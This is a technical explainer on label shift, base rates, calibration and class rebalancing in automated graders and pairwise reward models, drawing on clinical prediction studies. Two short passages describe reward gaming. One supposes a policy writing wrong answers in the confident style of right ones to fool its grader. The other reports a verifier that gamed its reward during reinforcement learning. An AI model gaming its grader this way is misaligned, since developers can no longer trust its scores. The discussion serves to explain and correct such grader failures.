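# Label shift in reward models and automated graders

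## What is a base rate, and why does a grader depend on it?

Label shift is a change in how common each category is in a dataset, while the members of each category look the same as before. In winter, for example, a larger share of coughing patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia causes the same symptoms as it does in August. In AI development, label shift affects graders, which are models that score another model's answers. The categories are good answers and bad ones. A grader learns or assumes some mix of the two, and when developers use it where the mix is different, its scores can be systematically wrong even though the grader hasn't changed.

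### Graders and what people use them for

Language models produce answers far faster than people can check them. A program can check some answers, for instance by running tests on code. There is often no program that can check essays, advice or long proofs in plain English, so developers use another model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls such a model a "grader", a word it also uses for plain code and human reviewers. It describes model-based graders as flexible but variable from run to run, and says they need to be checked against human experts.

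Model-based graders come in several forms. A reward model is a grader trained to give a numerical score. A verifier judges whether an answer is correct. An LLM judge is a language model prompted, rather than trained, to grade. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer.

The most familiar use of a grader is to measure how well a model performs. A developer runs the model on a set of tasks, has the grader pass or fail each answer, and reports the share that passed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that these figures directly inform decisions about releasing a model.

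Graders also select answers. In best-of-n, a system samples n answers to the same question and keeps the one the grader scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the same language-model grader to select whole solutions this way and to grade the individual steps of a task.

In reinforcement learning, the grader scores answers from the model being trained, called the policy. The score is the reward, and training updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a move from fixed checking programs to LLM judges in areas where no reference answer exists.

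### From score to verdict

A grader usually produces a score, which a threshold then turns into a pass or a fail. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service the company is now withdrawing, includes a sample prompt that awards 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for a rough match and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would change the rough matches from passes to fails, even though the answers and scores stay the same.

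Some graders give a score that can be read as the probability that the answer is good. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) derives the threshold for acting on such a probability from the harms of the two possible mistakes. If operating on a benign tumour does one ninth as much harm as missing a malignant one, surgeons should operate whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 10%. For a grader, passing a bad answer is often worse than failing a good one. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold for passing should be 0.9. This reasoning works only if an answer that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being good.

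### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

The base rate is the share of answers in a set that are truly good. Statisticians also call it the prior, and doctors call it the prevalence. It is a property of the set of answers, not of the grader, and it changes whenever somebody alters the questions, the model that answers them or the way of picking answers. Anthropic reports in a guide that language models went from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It also recommends keeping some test suites that a model mostly fails at first and others that it should pass almost every time. A developer who uses one grader for both kinds of suite uses it at two very different base rates.

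A grader is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are good. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor p as perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs, where y is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and observed frequency. People compute it by grouping answers with similar scores and averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size.

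Discrimination is how well a grader's scores rank good answers above bad ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and scoring at random gives 0.5.

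The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score and the truth (1 or 0). It reflects both properties, and lower is better. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) expresses it as the variance of the labels, minus the variance the scores explain, plus a penalty for miscalibration.

A grader can have either property without the other. Suppose half of 100 answers are good. An informative grader scores 50 of them at 0.9, of which 45 are good, and the other 50 at 0.1, of which 5 are good. Dividing all its scores by 100 keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-n would choose the same ones. But every score is now below 0.01, so any sensible threshold would fail every answer. Van Calster and colleagues use the same example to make this point about a cancer model. A third grader ignores the answers and outputs the base rate, 0.5, every time.

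| Grader (base rate 50%) | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative: scores 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The same scores divided by 100 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The constant grader is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot identify or reward good answers. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the same kind of predictor to distinguish calibration from accuracy. ECE can even be lower for a constant predictor than for a better one. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a measured ECE of at least one third, while the error of one who always says 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a grader is good.

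Real models fall between these extremes. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model for diagnosing ovarian tumours on 894 new patients. Its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more patients had cancer than its probabilities implied.

### One grader, two base rates

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good answers (its true positive rate) and 30% of bad ones (its false positive rate). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with these rates as its running example. Now suppose the grader receives two sets of 1,000 answers, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 10%.

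| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 500 | 100 |
| – accepted | 450 | 90 |
| – rejected | 50 | 10 |
| Bad answers | 500 | 900 |
| – accepted | 150 | 270 |
| – rejected | 350 | 630 |
| All accepted | 600 | 360 |
| Precision | 450/600 = 75% | 90/360 = 25% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Youden's J | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are truly good. It falls from 75% to 25% when the base rate drops from 50% to 10%. The grader still accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, but there are now nine bad answers for every good one, so most of the answers it accepts are bad. Rejections become more reliable, because the share of good answers among them falls from 12.5% to under 2%.

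Writing π for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Acceptance is three times as common among good answers as among bad ones (0.9 against 0.3), so it multiplies the odds that an answer is good by three. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 25%. This is Bayes' rule, and it applies to a numerical score just as it does to a verdict. A score that is meant as a probability combines the evidence in the answer with an assumption about how common good answers are, so a new base rate multiplies the correct odds by a constant factor.

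So the base rate matters only to the extent that the grader makes errors. With a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, precision is 100% at any base rate above zero. But a grader with small error rates can still have low precision when positives are rare. In a simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024), a classifier's precision was 0.87 with nine negatives to each positive and 0.39 with 99 to each, at the same true and false positive rates.

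Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.6 in both columns. It ranges from −1 for a grader that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one, and is 0 for a grader that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Collot and colleagues show that J is also the fraction of a true difference in quality that appears in the grader's acceptance rates. Here the share of good answers differs by 40 percentage points between the two sets, so the acceptance rates, 60% and 36%, differ by 0.6 times 40, or 24 points.

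### What label shift is, and what it is not

Let x be the question and answer the grader sees, and let y be whether the answer is good. Let p be the distribution developers used to train or tune the grader, and q the distribution they use it on. Label shift means that q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). The base rate changes, but good answers and bad answers are each drawn from the same population as before. A clean way to produce label shift is to discard most of the good answers at random from a pool of graded answers.

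*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), the source of the pneumonia example, proves that any fixed classifier keeps its true and false positive rates under label shift. The table of 1,000 answers relies on this result. It holds because the verdict depends on the label only through x, and the distribution of x given the label has not changed. Lee and colleagues make a somewhat weaker assumption for LLM judges, requiring only that the judge's verdicts, given the true label, have the same distribution in both places.

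Suppose a developer tunes a grader on algebra questions and then applies it to a set with more geometry. If an answer with given features is still exactly as likely to be good as before, then p(x) has changed but p(y|x) has not, which statisticians call covariate shift. The share of good answers may fall, but a score that correctly stated the probability for each answer remains correct, whereas under label shift it becomes wrong. A developer therefore can't tell from a drop in the base rate alone whether the scores need adjusting.

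Good or bad answers can also start to look different from before, which changes p(x|y). For example, a policy might learn to write its wrong answers in the confident, well-organised style of right ones. The grader in the table might then accept 60% of bad answers instead of 30%, and J would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Correcting for the base rate can't undo this, because the grader has become worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

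The standard for acceptable answers may also change, as when a company rewrites its policy. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this concept shift and describes it as the hardest case for any learning system, because only new labels can reveal it.

Label shift is an idealisation for graders, and perhaps fits them less well than it fits medicine. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Correctness does not cause an answer's wording in quite that way. Also, replacing a weak policy with a strong one will usually both raise the base rate and change the style of the answers.

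### Which measures move with the base rate

Under pure label shift, the true positive rate, false positive rate, Youden's J and AUROC don't change, because each is calculated separately for good or bad answers or by comparing the two groups. Precision changes, and ECE and the Brier score generally do too. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also changes unless the grader is equally reliable on good and bad answers.

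Accuracy is the measure most likely to mislead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct. A judge that accepts 98% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a J of 0.08. It is right about 94% of the time at a base rate of 95%, but only about 19% of the time at a base rate of 10%.

The informative grader from the earlier example, with its scores of 0.9 and 0.1, shows the effect on calibration most clearly. When the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, its AUROC stays at 0.90, but only half of the answers it scores 0.9 are now good, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.144. Its Brier score stays at 0.09, but only because it makes equal errors on good and bad answers. That score was far better than any constant grader's when the base rate was 50%, but now a grader that always outputs the new base rate,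 0.1, gets the same score.

*A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* reports the same pattern in simulated data. When the true rate of risky cases was set to 1%, one model's AUROC stayed near 0.971, but its average predicted risk was 6.2%, about six times the true rate.

J suits some purposes better than others. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by its balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the judge will be used to compare models' pass rates. Van Calster and colleagues object to setting a threshold by maximising J, because this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious, which they almost never are in medicine. These positions are compatible because they concern different uses. J measures how well a grader preserves the difference between two models, which is what a comparison requires. But anyone about to act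 on a single accepted answer needs to know how likely it is to be good, and that depends on the base rate.

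## What does rebalancing the training labels do to a grader?

If only one in ten answers in a grader's training data is good, the grader can be right 90% of the time by rejecting everything. Many developers therefore rebalance the data so that good and bad answers count equally. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains language models to check scientific answers, does this so that the models don't "rely on label priors instead of reasoning".

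Undersampling discards examples of the more common class at random. Oversampling duplicates examples of the rarer class. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new examples by interpolating between similar members of the rarer class. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged and gives errors on the rarer class more weight in the training loss.

Rebalancing the training labels worsens calibration, and for simple models a one-line formula gives the size of the effect. Researchers who test whether it improves discrimination, as is commonly believed, mostly find no improvement, although most of these tests use clinical risk models rather than language-model graders.

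### How far the scores move

Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer x is good:

odds(good | x) = [p(x | good) / p(x | bad)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first ratio is the evidence in the answer itself. Discarding or duplicating answers at random produces pure label shift, so it leaves this ratio alone and changes only the second one. Let π_train be the base rate after rebalancing and π_use the base rate where the grader works. Writing the equation once for each base rate, dividing and taking logarithms gives:

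logit(correct probability) = logit(score) + logit(π_use) − logit(π_train)

Every logit moves by the same constant, which is the difference between the log odds of the two base rates. Statisticians call this adjustment prior correction. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, writes it in terms of the score s:

correct probability = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·t), where r = π_use / π_train and t = (1 − π_use) / (1 − π_train)

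For a grader trained at 50% and used at 10%, the constant is −2.2, which amounts to dividing the odds by nine.

| Score after balanced training | Odds | Odds divided by nine | Correct probability at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 81 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 |

A developer who wants to accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being good would need a threshold of 0.988 on the raw scores.

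Rebalancing can make a grader's scores too high when good answers are rare. Suppose a pool of 1,000 answers has 100 good ones, and 20 answers in the pool look almost the same, 10 good and 10 bad. To balance the pool, the developer discards eight of every nine bad answers, which leaves about one of the 10 similar bad ones. The grader then trains on 10 good answers and one bad one, so it learns to score such answers at about 0.9, even though only half of them were good in the original pool.

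Class weights have the same effect. If errors on good answers are weighted w times as heavily as errors on bad ones, the score that minimises the expected loss corresponds to w times the true odds that the answer is good. This holds for both cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and squared error.

If rebalancing only adds a constant to every logit, the order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. But rebalancing has only this effect when the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and has enough data to learn them. A model that is too simple can reduce its errors on some answers only by increasing them on others, and rebalancing changes how much each error counts in training. Discarding data also makes every estimate noisier. Either effect could improve or worsen the ranking, so only experiments can show whether rebalancing helps discrimination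 in practice.

### Clinical models shift by the predicted amount

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each. The scenarios varied in training set size (2,500 or 5,000 patients), number of predictors (3 to 24) and share of patients with the outcome (1%, 10% or 30%). In each run they fitted logistic regression models to the original data and to data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested the models on 100,000 simulated patients at the original base rate. They also built models to diagnose ovarian cancer from the records of 3,369 women with tumours, of which 20% were malignant.

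The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant you add to a model's logits to make its predictions right on average. A negative value means the predictions are too high. For models trained on the original data, the median intercept was within 0.05 of zero in every scenario. For a model trained on balanced data, the formula gives an intercept equal to the logit of the original base rate, because the logit of 50% is zero.

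In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained clinical models on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the training data. One was a logistic regression model for coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of the patients had.

| Data | Original base rate | Intercept from the formula | Measured intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
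| Simulation (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian cancer | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary disease (Andersen and colleagues) | 11% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |

In the ovarian cancer study, the models trained on balanced data overestimated risk so much that using them at any treatment threshold of 30% or higher did more harm than treating nobody.

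### Discrimination rarely improves

In the simulations of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, models trained on the original data always had a median AUROC at least as high as models trained on balanced data. Undersampling often reduced AUROC, especially when the outcome was rare and there were many predictors. In the ovarian cancer study, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 whatever the researchers did to the training data.

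Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived how the probabilities a model learns from resampled data relate to the true ones, and used this to correct the model's probabilities. They tested the correction with logistic regression and tree-based models on two kinds of simulated data and on records from a large stroke trial. Models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated. The correction generally improved calibration and left AUROC the same, as expected if the miscalibration is a constant shift.

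Andersen and colleagues used ten datasets, in which the outcome occurred in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases, and models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.010 with SMOTE. The median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Undersampling clearly improved AUROC in one case, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118.

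The strongest evidence for the common belief comes from Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each, and trained 30 models on every dataset by combining six learning algorithms with five treatments of the data, including no correction. When 2% of patients had the outcome, undersampling raised the median AUROC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82. It lowered the AUROC of XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, from 0.82 to 0.79. Plain logistic regression reached 0.84 on the untouched data. So in this scenario rebalancing improved the algorithms that had performed badly with rare outcomes, but none of them did better than logistic regression without rebalancing.

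These are all clinical models that predict an outcome from a table of measurements such as age or tumour size, not language-model graders. The formula applies to any grader, but the finding about discrimination is empirical and may not hold for a large network that reads text.

The belief probably persists because researchers often judge rebalancing by measures that depend on a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the ovarian cancer models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the data raised this to around 70%, but the share of benign tumours they cleared fell from 96% to about 76%. Lowering the threshold on the original models to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect. A well-specified grader trained on balanced data and used with a threshold of 0.5 accepts any answer that looks more typical of good answers than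 of bad ones. That rule maximises Youden's J, but at a base rate of 10% it accepts some answers that have only about a 10% chance of being good.

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined how much the verdict on SMOTE depends on the performance measure used. They compared SMOTE with no resampling on all 636 pairings of 106 datasets with six learning algorithms.

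| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of true positive and true negative rates, at a threshold | 83.5% |
| F1, which combines precision and recall at a threshold | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

SMOTE also made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 pairs. For random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the geometric mean. But the survey also reports a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. That benchmark didn't include strong tree ensembles, and later work by Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing helps weak learning algorithms but not strong ones.

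### Why recalibration did not always undo the damage

If rebalancing only added a constant to the logits, subtracting that constant would fully repair the scores. For logistic regression, this correction nearly works. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted the intercept on the original data, which brought the median error to within 0.07 of zero in almost every scenario. The exception was a model with 24 predictors and about 50 training cases left after undersampling.

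Carriero and colleagues also refitted only the intercept, but on more flexible models, and many of these stayed miscalibrated because their logits were wrong in spread as well as in level. The calibration slope measures spread. It is 1 if differences between logits are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. When 2% of patients had the outcome, oversampling lowered the median slope of XGBoost from 0.84 to 0.25, so differences between logits were four times too large. If such a model gives one patient a risk of 50% and another a risk of 98%, it puts the second patient's odds at 49 times the first's, but the true ratio is about 2.6. Refitting the intercept adds the same constant to both logits, which leaves the ratio at 49.

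Overfitting is the likely cause. At a base rate of 2%, oversampling the rare class until the two classes are balanced puts about 49 copies of each rare case into the training data. A flexible algorithm can fit those copies and then make far too confident predictions about anything that resembles them.

Other recalibration methods can correct the spread. Platt scaling fits both an intercept and a slope, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Across five datasets, Liu found that SMOTE raised the ECE of tree ensembles from 0.052 to 0.061, and that Platt scaling then reduced it to 0.021. SMOTE also raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after recalibration, partly because that step used 30% of the training data. Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so it isn't clear that SMOTE contributed anything to the final result.

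In the same study, prior correction failed on gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. It changed their ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE's synthetic examples change what the rare class looks like, which breaks the assumption behind the formula. The correction may also have failed for the simpler reason that there was little shift to correct. Balancing the data with SMOTE had raised these models' ECE by less than 0.01, so they had apparently picked up little of the new base rate.

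### Flexible models can ignore the new base rate

The formula describes what a model should learn from rebalanced data, but a model flexible enough to fit every training label may learn something else. In the intensive-care example from Andersen and colleagues, undersampling and oversampling both balanced the data. Undersampling made the random forest's Brier score much worse, but oversampling raised it only from 0.016 to 0.017. One plausible explanation is that extra copies of training cases have little effect on a tree that already sorts those cases into nearly pure groups.

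The effect of class weights can fade as a neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments, including some with label shift, and reached similar conclusions.

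Once a network classifies every training example correctly and confidently, the loss on each is close to zero, so multiplying it by a weight changes little. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A grader fine-tuned for only one or two passes over its data may never reach that stage, in which case the weights would still shift its scores. The size of the shift therefore depends on when training stops, and a developer can't predict it from the weights alone.

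Logit adjustment rebalances without weights. Menon and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for image classifiers with many categories, some of them very rare. The developer trains the network on the original data, then subtracts the logarithm of each category's training frequency from its logit (*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, 2023). With two categories, this is prior correction to a base rate of 50%. The adjustment can also be built into the training loss. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment relies on each category looking the same in training and in use, which is doubtful when a category has only a few training examples.

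Using balanced sampling and logit adjustment together can correct for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested them separately and together on an image dataset whose most common category had 100 times as many examples as its rarest. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest categories from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

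*Prior2Posterior* (2024) corrects a model that has learned only part of a new base rate by using the model's average prediction, rather than the label counts, as the base rate to correct from. This improved the accuracy of a range of existing image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The equivalent check is easy to run on a grader trained on balanced labels. If its average score on fresh data with the same label mix isn't close to 50%, the formula with π_train = 50% will give the wrong correction.

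### When rebalancing is worth it

Rebalancing can save a lot of money when one class is rare. Suppose a developer measures how good and bad answers differ on some feature by comparing the two groups' averages. The variance of that comparison is proportional to 1/n_good + 1/n_bad. With 1,000 training examples at a base rate of 2%, the sum is 1/20 + 1/980, or 0.051. With 500 of each it is 0.004, about thirteen times smaller. Epidemiologists use this in case-control studies, and Carriero and colleagues compare undersampling to those studies. Gary King and Langche Zeng made the same argument in 2001 for political events such as wars. It applies to graders when a cheap test can identify the good answers before the developer pays for something expensive, such as written critiques or training compute. The developer can then correct the scores with the formula.

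The same arithmetic shows why fully balancing the labels is often a mistake when the data already exists. Suppose a developer has 100 good answers and 9,900 bad ones. Keeping only 500 of the bad ones increases the standard error of the comparison by about 9%. Keeping only 100, to match the number of good answers, increases it by about 41%.

There is less evidence on fine-tuned language models, and it is mixed. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to assign topics to news articles. Most topics don't apply to most articles, so positive labels are rare.

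| Training method | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.8 | 7.8 |
| Oversampling rare topics | 68.7 | 9.4 |
| Weighting positives by topic frequency | 67.2 | 14.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 |

Oversampling improved macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each topic, by about as much as it varied between training runs, and made calibration worse. Focal loss improved both macro-F1 and calibration. It gives less weight to examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently, whatever their class, so it isn't designed to change the base rate. These results fit the clinical pattern, but they don't show whether any method improved the ranking, because F1 depends on a threshold.

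Oversampling can also sharply reduce accuracy. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) oversampled rare classes before fine-tuning small language models on health data. In the worst case, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on one task fell from 63.2% to 0.7%. The paper's explanation is that duplicating rare examples amplifies the noise in them.

The best case for rebalancing comes from training graders by reinforcement learning. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trained a verifier this way on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and found that it learned to game its reward. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem. If the reward is for a correct verdict, a verifier that rejects everything earns 75% of the maximum on the original data but 50% on balanced data. *LaSeR* (2025), which trains a language model to score its own answers, found that class weights reduced its bias towards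 the majority class while its reasoning accuracy stayed high. In these cases rebalancing prevents a training failure that the clinical studies did not need to test for, because their models were much simpler.

The scores still need correcting before they can be read as probabilities. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a language model to state its confidence in each of its claims. Correct claims came to dominate during training, which pushed the model towards high confidence in everything. The training therefore uses a Brier score that gives the rarer class more weight. In a batch of 160 correct claims and 40 incorrect ones, an incorrect claim counts nearly four times as much as a correct one. With that weighting, the model minimises its loss on a claim with an 80% chance of being correct by stating a confidence of about 51%.

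## Does a reward model trained on pairs of answers have a base rate?

Class balance is a problem for graders that learn from single answers, each labelled good or bad. Most reward models learn from pairs instead. Somebody picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. Every pair has one winner, so the model can't learn from the pairs what share of answers are good. But the base rate still matters when a developer uses a single answer's score to decide whether that answer is good.

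### How the Bradley-Terry model works

Most reward models use a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the version for language models. Each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes:

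P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into a probability. The gap between two scores is therefore the log odds that the higher-scoring answer wins. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that A will win σ(2) = 88% of comparisons. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, because a constant added to both scores cancels. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss.

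The order of the answers doesn't matter either. If a developer shuffles each pair, the first answer wins 50% of the time, however good or bad the answers are. A grader that reads both answers together needs this shuffling because it could otherwise learn to favour one position, but a model that scores each answer separately has the same loss whichever answer comes first. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that pairs have no positive or negative class, since each pair is equivalent to its flipped copy with the opposite label. The true positive rate, true negative rate and accuracy are therefore equal. A reward model that picks the better answer in 80% of pairs has a Youden's J of 0.6, and it can't raise its accuracy by giving the same verdict every time.

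The order of the answers in each pair does matter when researchers measure calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives A a 70% chance in each of ten comparisons, and A wins seven. If the researchers record only the probability that the model gave to each winner, they have seven predictions of 0.7 and three of 0.3, all of which came true. The measured ECE is then 0.42, when it should be 0. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a flipped copy of every pair. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores the preferred item second in every pair, and notes that its calibration plots therefore cover only half of the probability range.

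### The base rate is what cancels

Some developers make pairs from answers they can check. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a maths verifier this way in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They collected ten answers to each problem, and their loss compared every correct answer with every incorrect one. They discarded problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, which are the problems with the most extreme base rates.

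Bayes' rule shows what such a model learns. Suppose each pair contains a random good answer and a random bad answer to the same prompt. The odds that A is the good one are the evidence for A divided by the evidence for B, where the evidence is the ratio p(answer | good) / p(answer | bad). A model that fits these pairs perfectly gives each answer the score:

r = log[p(answer | good) / p(answer | bad)] + c

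where c is an arbitrary constant for the prompt. A pass/fail grader's log odds contain the same evidence plus the log odds of the base rate. To get the probability that an answer is good, a developer has to remove the constant and put the base rate π back in:

logit(probability of good) = r − c + logit(π)

Under pure label shift the evidence doesn't change, so scores used only to compare answers to the same prompt need no correction. But nobody can tell from the scores alone whether an answer is more likely to be good or bad. Human preferences tell us even less about this, because an answer can win a comparison and still be bad.

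### Reading one score as a probability

Putting a single score r through the sigmoid gives the probability that the answer beats one that scores exactly zero. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how good a zero-scoring answer is, so σ(r) is not the probability that the answer is good. Lambert nonetheless describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is of high quality, by which he means that it would be the chosen answer in a pair.

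*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that anyone who needs calibrated confidence must add a separate calibration layer. The simplest is Platt scaling, which fits σ(a·r + b) to answers with known labels. The fitted intercept b depends on both the arbitrary constant in r and the base rate of those answers. If the developer uses the grader on answers with a different base rate, its probabilities need prior correction, like those of any pass/fail grader.

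### Training on pairs that are too easy

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, but multiplying the scores by a constant changes the gaps and therefore the predicted probabilities. The right scale depends on how different the two answers in a pair usually are.

Suppose a reward model estimates each answer's quality with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 point. Each training pair matches a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and their true quality always differs by 3 points. The policy's answers differ from each other by only 0.5 points. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that the answer with the higher estimate is better equal the true gap times the estimated gap. Training therefore teaches the model to multiply its estimates by 3, but the correct multiplier for the policy's answers is 0.5.

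| Gap between the two estimates | Predicted chance that the higher one is better | Correct chance for the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 82% | 56% |
| 1 point | 95% | 62% |
| 2 points | 99.8% | 73% |

The model picks the better answer in 98% of the training pairs. On the policy's pairs, it is right 64% of the time, but its average confidence is 88%.

The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so best-of-n and any method that converts rewards to ranks still make the same choices. Prior correction can't fix the probabilities, because the error here is in the slope. The developer would have to refit the slope on pairs from the policy, which in this example means dividing every score by six.

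Easy pairs can also damage the ranking, which rescaling can't fix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle truthfulness.

Some training methods make pairs easier on purpose. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for role-playing chatbots. An early version scored unlabelled pairs, and the researchers kept those it separated confidently. One remedy for pairs it separated poorly was to have a language model rewrite the rejected answer to be less fluent and engaging. The finished model beat a standard Bradley-Terry model by 13% at ranking. But a score scale learned from such pairs probably makes a model overconfident when it compares two ordinary samples from one policy.

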